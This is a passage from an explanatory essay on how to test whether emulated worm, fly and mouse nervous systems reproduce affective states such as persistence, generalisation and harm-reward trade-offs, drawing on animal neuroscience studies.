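Fly researchers have done the biological half of a similar test. In *Hunger- and thirst-sensing neurons modulate a neuroendocrine network*, they reduced an insulin-like peptide in a few neurons that sense hunger and thirst, and measured how much sugar solution and water the flies drank. They also turned down *Amontillado*, the peptide-processing gene that Shiu and colleagues had targeted in the Usnea cells. Neither experiment can be repeated in Shiu's model, because it has no peptides and researchers can only silence whole neurons in it.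 Experiments had shown that flies need five cell types to start feeding on sugar. In the model, silencing three of the five cut the motor neuron's firing by more than a fifth.

Animals born without a signal may have adapted to its absence, so testers should use animals that lost it as adults where possible. Mountoufaris and colleagues, for example, disrupted oxytocin and vasopressin receptors in adult mice.

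### States that last, grow and spread

A reflex ends soon after its cause, while a frightened animal may stay on edge for minutes and treat harmless things as threats. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, describe four features of emotional states that researchers can look for in any species:

- Valence: the state is positive or negative, and opposite states tend to produce opposite behaviour, such as approach and withdrawal.
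- Scalability: the response varies with the strength of the cause. An octopus may rely on camouflage at first, then squirt ink and jet away as a threat gets closer.
- Persistence: the state outlasts its cause. Flies stay agitated after repeated puffs of air, and dopamine controls how long this lasts.
- Generalisation: the state changes responses to other things. Honeybees that researchers had shaken hard responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell.

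Flies provide good benchmarks for scalability, persistence and generalisation. The Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering emotion in the brain* (2018) reports that scientists have measured all three in flies that see a dark shadow overhead. In a 2015 study, William Gibson, David Anderson and colleagues found that shadows drove flies away from food, and that the flies took longer to return after more shadows. An emulated fly should take about as long to return as a real fly does after the same number of shadows.

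A more recent study, *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, tracked how flies moved in an open arena after social isolation, sexual deprivation or mechanical shock. Longer treatments caused larger changes. Most treatments ended before the flies entered the arena, so the effects must have outlasted the treatments at least briefly.

Checking one feature at a time isn't enough. The faulty smell system in the brain-and-nerve-cord model shows this, although its Kenyon cells encode odours, not emotions. The table gives the share of these cells that fired.

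| Input to the smell receptors | Original model | Model with weakened connections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 spikes a second | 68% | 8% |
| 120 spikes a second | 77% | 68% |
| None, after earlier input | 67% | 4% |

The original model's activity persists after the input stops, but only because the cells are stuck on, and it hardly changes with the input. In the corrected version, activity grows with the input but stops when the input does, so a test that measured only persistence would score the faulty original higher.

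Testing for generalisation can also stop builders from fitting an emulation to the test. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* describes a "fan-in/fan-out" arrangement, in which many causes produce one state and that state has many effects. Builders could adjust an emulated fly using data on air puffs, and testers could then expose it to shadows and measure its feeding. A fly that has only learned to imitate agitation after air puffs should fail.

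The four features aren't enough on their own to identify affect, and Anderson and Adolphs accept that each may have evolved for several purposes. A model could have all four and still not match any particular animal. The evidence comes from matching measurements of the original animal, such as how long its fear lasts and how much stronger the fear gets after a second threat.

### Trading harm against reward

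Animals often have to accept some harm to get something they want. In 2016 Dipon Ghosh, Michael Nitabach and colleagues tested whether worms would cross a barrier that could dry them out if the smell of food was on the other side. Hungry worms were more willing to cross. An amine that acts outside synapses makes the worm's sensors more sensitive to the barrier, and hunger suppresses this signal. A model built only from wiring would lack the signal, so it should get the effect of hunger wrong even if it detects the barrier and the food correctly.

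Flies make similar trade-offs. In 2011 Karla Kaun and colleagues found that flies would endure electric shocks to reach an odour they had learned to associate with alcohol. In a test that John Vogel and colleagues introduced in 1971, thirsty rats receive shocks when they drink, and drugs that reduce anxiety make them accept more shocks. Researchers could give an emulated rat this test with and without a simulated anti-anxiety drug, which would check two systems at once.

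Trade-offs leave one important thing open. Suppose an animal crosses the barrier whenever

b × reward > c × harm

where b and c are how much it cares about each. If an emulation doubles both b and c, it makes exactly the same choices, though everything might feel twice as intense. The test therefore checks only the ratio of b to c.

Different harms may also need separate tests. *Examining affective structure in chickens* points out that some unpleasant events may have mild but lasting effects, while others have powerful but brief ones. An emulation that gives the right weight to a brief shock might still give far too little weight to a week of hunger.

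### Activity deep in the brain

The most direct test is to predict the activity of particular affective cells and compare the prediction with recordings the builders haven't used. This could reveal faults that don't show in behaviour. In 2023 Tamás Füzesi and colleagues studied cells in the mouse hypothalamus that start the hormonal response to stress. The cells' activity changed when mice returned to a place where something good or bad had happened, and the cells' memory of bad events outlasted the mice's visible reaction. Watching an emulated mouse's behaviour would therefore not be enough to tell whether its stress system had calmed down. As Mountoufaris's mice showed, testers would also have to compare how long the activity lasts as well as its average level.

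Worms and flies have no hypothalamus, but they have cells that release neuromodulators and hormones. In flies, researchers can now match some of these cells to a connectome. The biotechnology news site GEN reports on a genetic toolkit for the neurons that release octopamine and a related chemical, tyramine. The toolkit can sometimes target a single pair of cells, so testers could activate the same pair in a living fly and in a model. Earlier studies had linked octopamine to both more and less aggression, and researchers using the toolkit found a previously unknown type of neuron that may help explain the conflicting results. A model that treated all octopamine cells alike would probably miss such differences.

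### Which animal to start with

Each test already has a biological benchmark in at least one small animal, and most have one in all three.

| Test | Worm | Fly | Mouse or rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and hormones | Drug responses in normal worms and mutants | Changes in activity after drugs that affect dopamine | Responses to morphine, ketamine and stress hormones |
| Removing a signal | Mutants without dopamine or normal peptide release | Flies with less of a peptide in chosen cells | Mice without dopamine, or with disrupted oxytocin receptors |
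| Lasting states | Roaming and dwelling | Agitation after air puffs or shadows | Aggression that outlasts a fight |
| Harm against reward | Crossing a dangerous barrier for food | Enduring shocks for an odour linked to alcohol | Drinking despite shocks |
| Activity of affective cells | Serotonin and peptide neurons | Dopamine, octopamine and hormone cells | Hypothalamus and brainstem |

The worm is probably the best place to start, because researchers have maps of its synapses, monoamines and peptides, and many mutants to test. Current worm models tend to focus on movement. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models the neurons that choose between common ways of crawling. Adding internal states such as roaming and dwelling would be a fairly modest next step, since these are also patterns of movement.

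Fly models already cover the whole brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate a nervous system of that size. The main obstacle is that the models lack the necessary chemistry. Builders would have to add receptors, peptides and hunger before most of these tests would be meaningful.

The experiments on mice are excellent, but there is no connectome of a whole mouse brain from which to build an emulation. Detailed simulations are also slow. Bossard and colleagues cite a model of part of a rat's cortex that needs about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes. At that speed, a 16-hour test like the one for roaming worms would take about a year and a half. Simpler neuron models would run much faster, but their builders would have to show that simplifying them hadn't changed how long moods last.

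No brain emulation project appears to have run any of these tests in full on affective circuits. The odour-learning studies come closest to testing a response to harm, but the programmers supplied the harm signal. Some researchers are asking for better tests. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to test emulations under controlled perturbations, as well as on how well they predict ordinary activity. The Carboncopies Foundation asks whether a digital fly switches between internal states as a real one does, and it is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to improve how researchers check their models. By contrast, the tests that Linssen and Koene proposed for people mostly measure skill.

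### Whether matching circuits feel

An emulated mouse that passed all these tests would have affective circuits that work very much like a mouse's, but the tests wouldn't show whether it felt anything. Anderson and Adolphs separate emotional states, which cause behaviour, from feelings, which they say researchers can currently assess only through what people report. *Animal emotion* explains that their definition puts "subjective" in brackets because they don't expect every animal's emotional states to include feelings. Other researchers write "fear-like" or "anxiety-like" for the same reason, according to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*.

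The tests are still worth running without an answer to that question. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* compares this kind of research to the study of colour blindness. A vision test can show that someone doesn't distinguish red from green, even though the tester can't experience what that person sees. Similarly, a test with drugs could show that an emulated mouse's opioid system works like a real mouse's, even if nobody knows what relief is like for either of them. People who disagree about whether any emulation can feel could still agree on how to test this one's opioid system and on whether it was faulty.
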